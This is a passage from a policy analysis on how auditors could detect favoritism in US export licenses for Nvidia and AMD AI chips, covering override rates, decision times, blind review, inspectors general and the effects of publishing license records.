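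The nine listed approvals cover 300,000 AMD chips and 272,000 Nvidia chips, although Nvidia is the larger company and lobbied hard. This crude comparison is some evidence against special treatment for Nvidia, but the other approvals could put Nvidia ahead.

### Checks that work with few cases

An auditor with only a few cases can study how officials reached each decision, for example by comparing reviewers' recommendations with the final decisions. If senior officials overruled reviewers on 2 percent of all export licenses and did the same for chips, three or more overrides among 21 chip approvals would happen by chance less than one time in 100. This test needs few chip cases because the comparison group is the rest of BIS's roughly 30,000 applications a year. Chip sales may divide departments more than other exports do, so a high override rate would not prove favoritism, but the auditor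 could use it to choose which files to read. The comparison would also help test the allegation that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told staff to approve H200 sales over other departments' objections.

Time to decision is another useful measure, because an official can help a firm by moving its application up the queue. J News Network reports that Nvidia applied on December 19, 2025 to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. BIS had issued its first H200 license by March 16. If that license came from the December applications, it took at most 87 days, compared with an average of 62 for all licenses in 2025. There is no sign of haste at that stage, though BIS changed the rule between those two dates. The auditor also needs the dates of every question to the applicant, since questions stop the clock and an official could use them to stall.

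The auditor should also see how officials applied each criterion to each buyer. Under the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) and the other agencies base their decisions on "records and information provided as part of the application process," so the file should contain what the reviewers relied on. Most of the conditions concern the chips or the seller, but a few vary from buyer to buyer, including how well the buyer screens its own customers. If two files had the same paragraph on screening, that would suggest that nobody had looked closely.

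Seven of the nine approvals listed in the published tables are for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks like a standard ceiling. A ceiling leaves officials less room to favor a buyer, but it also suggests that they did not adjust the quantity to the risk. BIS approved 150,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, with 75,000 from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD through a subsidiary. Officials may have meant the ceiling to apply to each seller's license, or they may have missed the connection between each company and its subsidiary. An auditor who counted each named buyer separately would also miss that connection.

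An auditor can test judgment through blind review, in which a second team decides a random sample of old cases without seeing the firm's name or the original result. If 60 sampled decisions all match the originals, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 5 percent. Some disagreement is normal, so the auditor should check whether it is more common, or more often in the applicant's favor, for politically connected firms. Reviewers would recognize an H200 sale even with the names removed, so for chips an auditor could instead write realistic test files and give half the reviewers a version with Nvidia as the seller and half a version with an unknown company. The files would otherwise be identical, so any consistent difference in decisions would come from the name.

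All of these checks require someone with the right to open the files, and an inspector general is the natural choice. In the steel program, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses that outsiders could not have seen, such as decision memos changed without a recorded reason. To be sure of finding such problems in chip licensing, its auditors would need deleted drafts and messages as well as finished files, and the right to interview reviewers without their superiors present. But inspectors general work inside the executive branch, and President Trump fired more than a dozen of them in January 2025. GAO, which works for Congress, could repeat the audit if an inspector general were removed or seemed too cautious.

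### Does publicity deter favoritism?

Fotak and colleagues doubt that publishing decisions prevents favoritism. They infer from share prices that investors foresaw the favoritism, and conclude that officials can sell political favors openly. Their share-price evidence is weak, but they found a pattern of favoritism even though the approvals and donations were public.

The records were public, but testing them for favoritism required matching thousands of requests with donations. Fotak and colleagues were presenting their results at conferences in 2021, after the administration that made the decisions had left office. Officials in 2019 had little reason to fear a statistical study that nobody had done yet. The evidence therefore counts only weakly against regular audits, which would compare decisions with donations while the program was still running.

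Publishing decisions could make favoritism worse. If firms see that donors get favorable decisions and no one is penalized, more firms will donate. Officials may also shift their favors to actions that aren't published, such as a slow investigation or the wording of a new rule. Publishing licenses, for example, would not have exposed the alleged delays in curbing chip smuggling.

People do respond when a disclosure names them and someone can demand an answer. BIS began requiring staff to record contacts in the steel program after the inspector general's 2019 alert. The House release gave legislators specific buyers to ask about, and Meeks said the agency seemed to have approved the licenses "with little scrutiny." Some of that pressure came from the scandal around Nvidia rather than from the records.

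The House release also came about because a committee chairman, Brian Mast, chose to make it in the middle of that scandal. AsiaOne quotes him as calling it the most detailed public disclosure in the history of ECRA, which dates from 2018. An official who signs a license today can reasonably expect that nobody will ever publish it. A publication date fixed by law would change that expectation. If records came out after a year, most of the officials who made the decisions would still be in office to answer for them. After five years, many would be gone, perhaps to jobs at the companies whose licenses they had approved.
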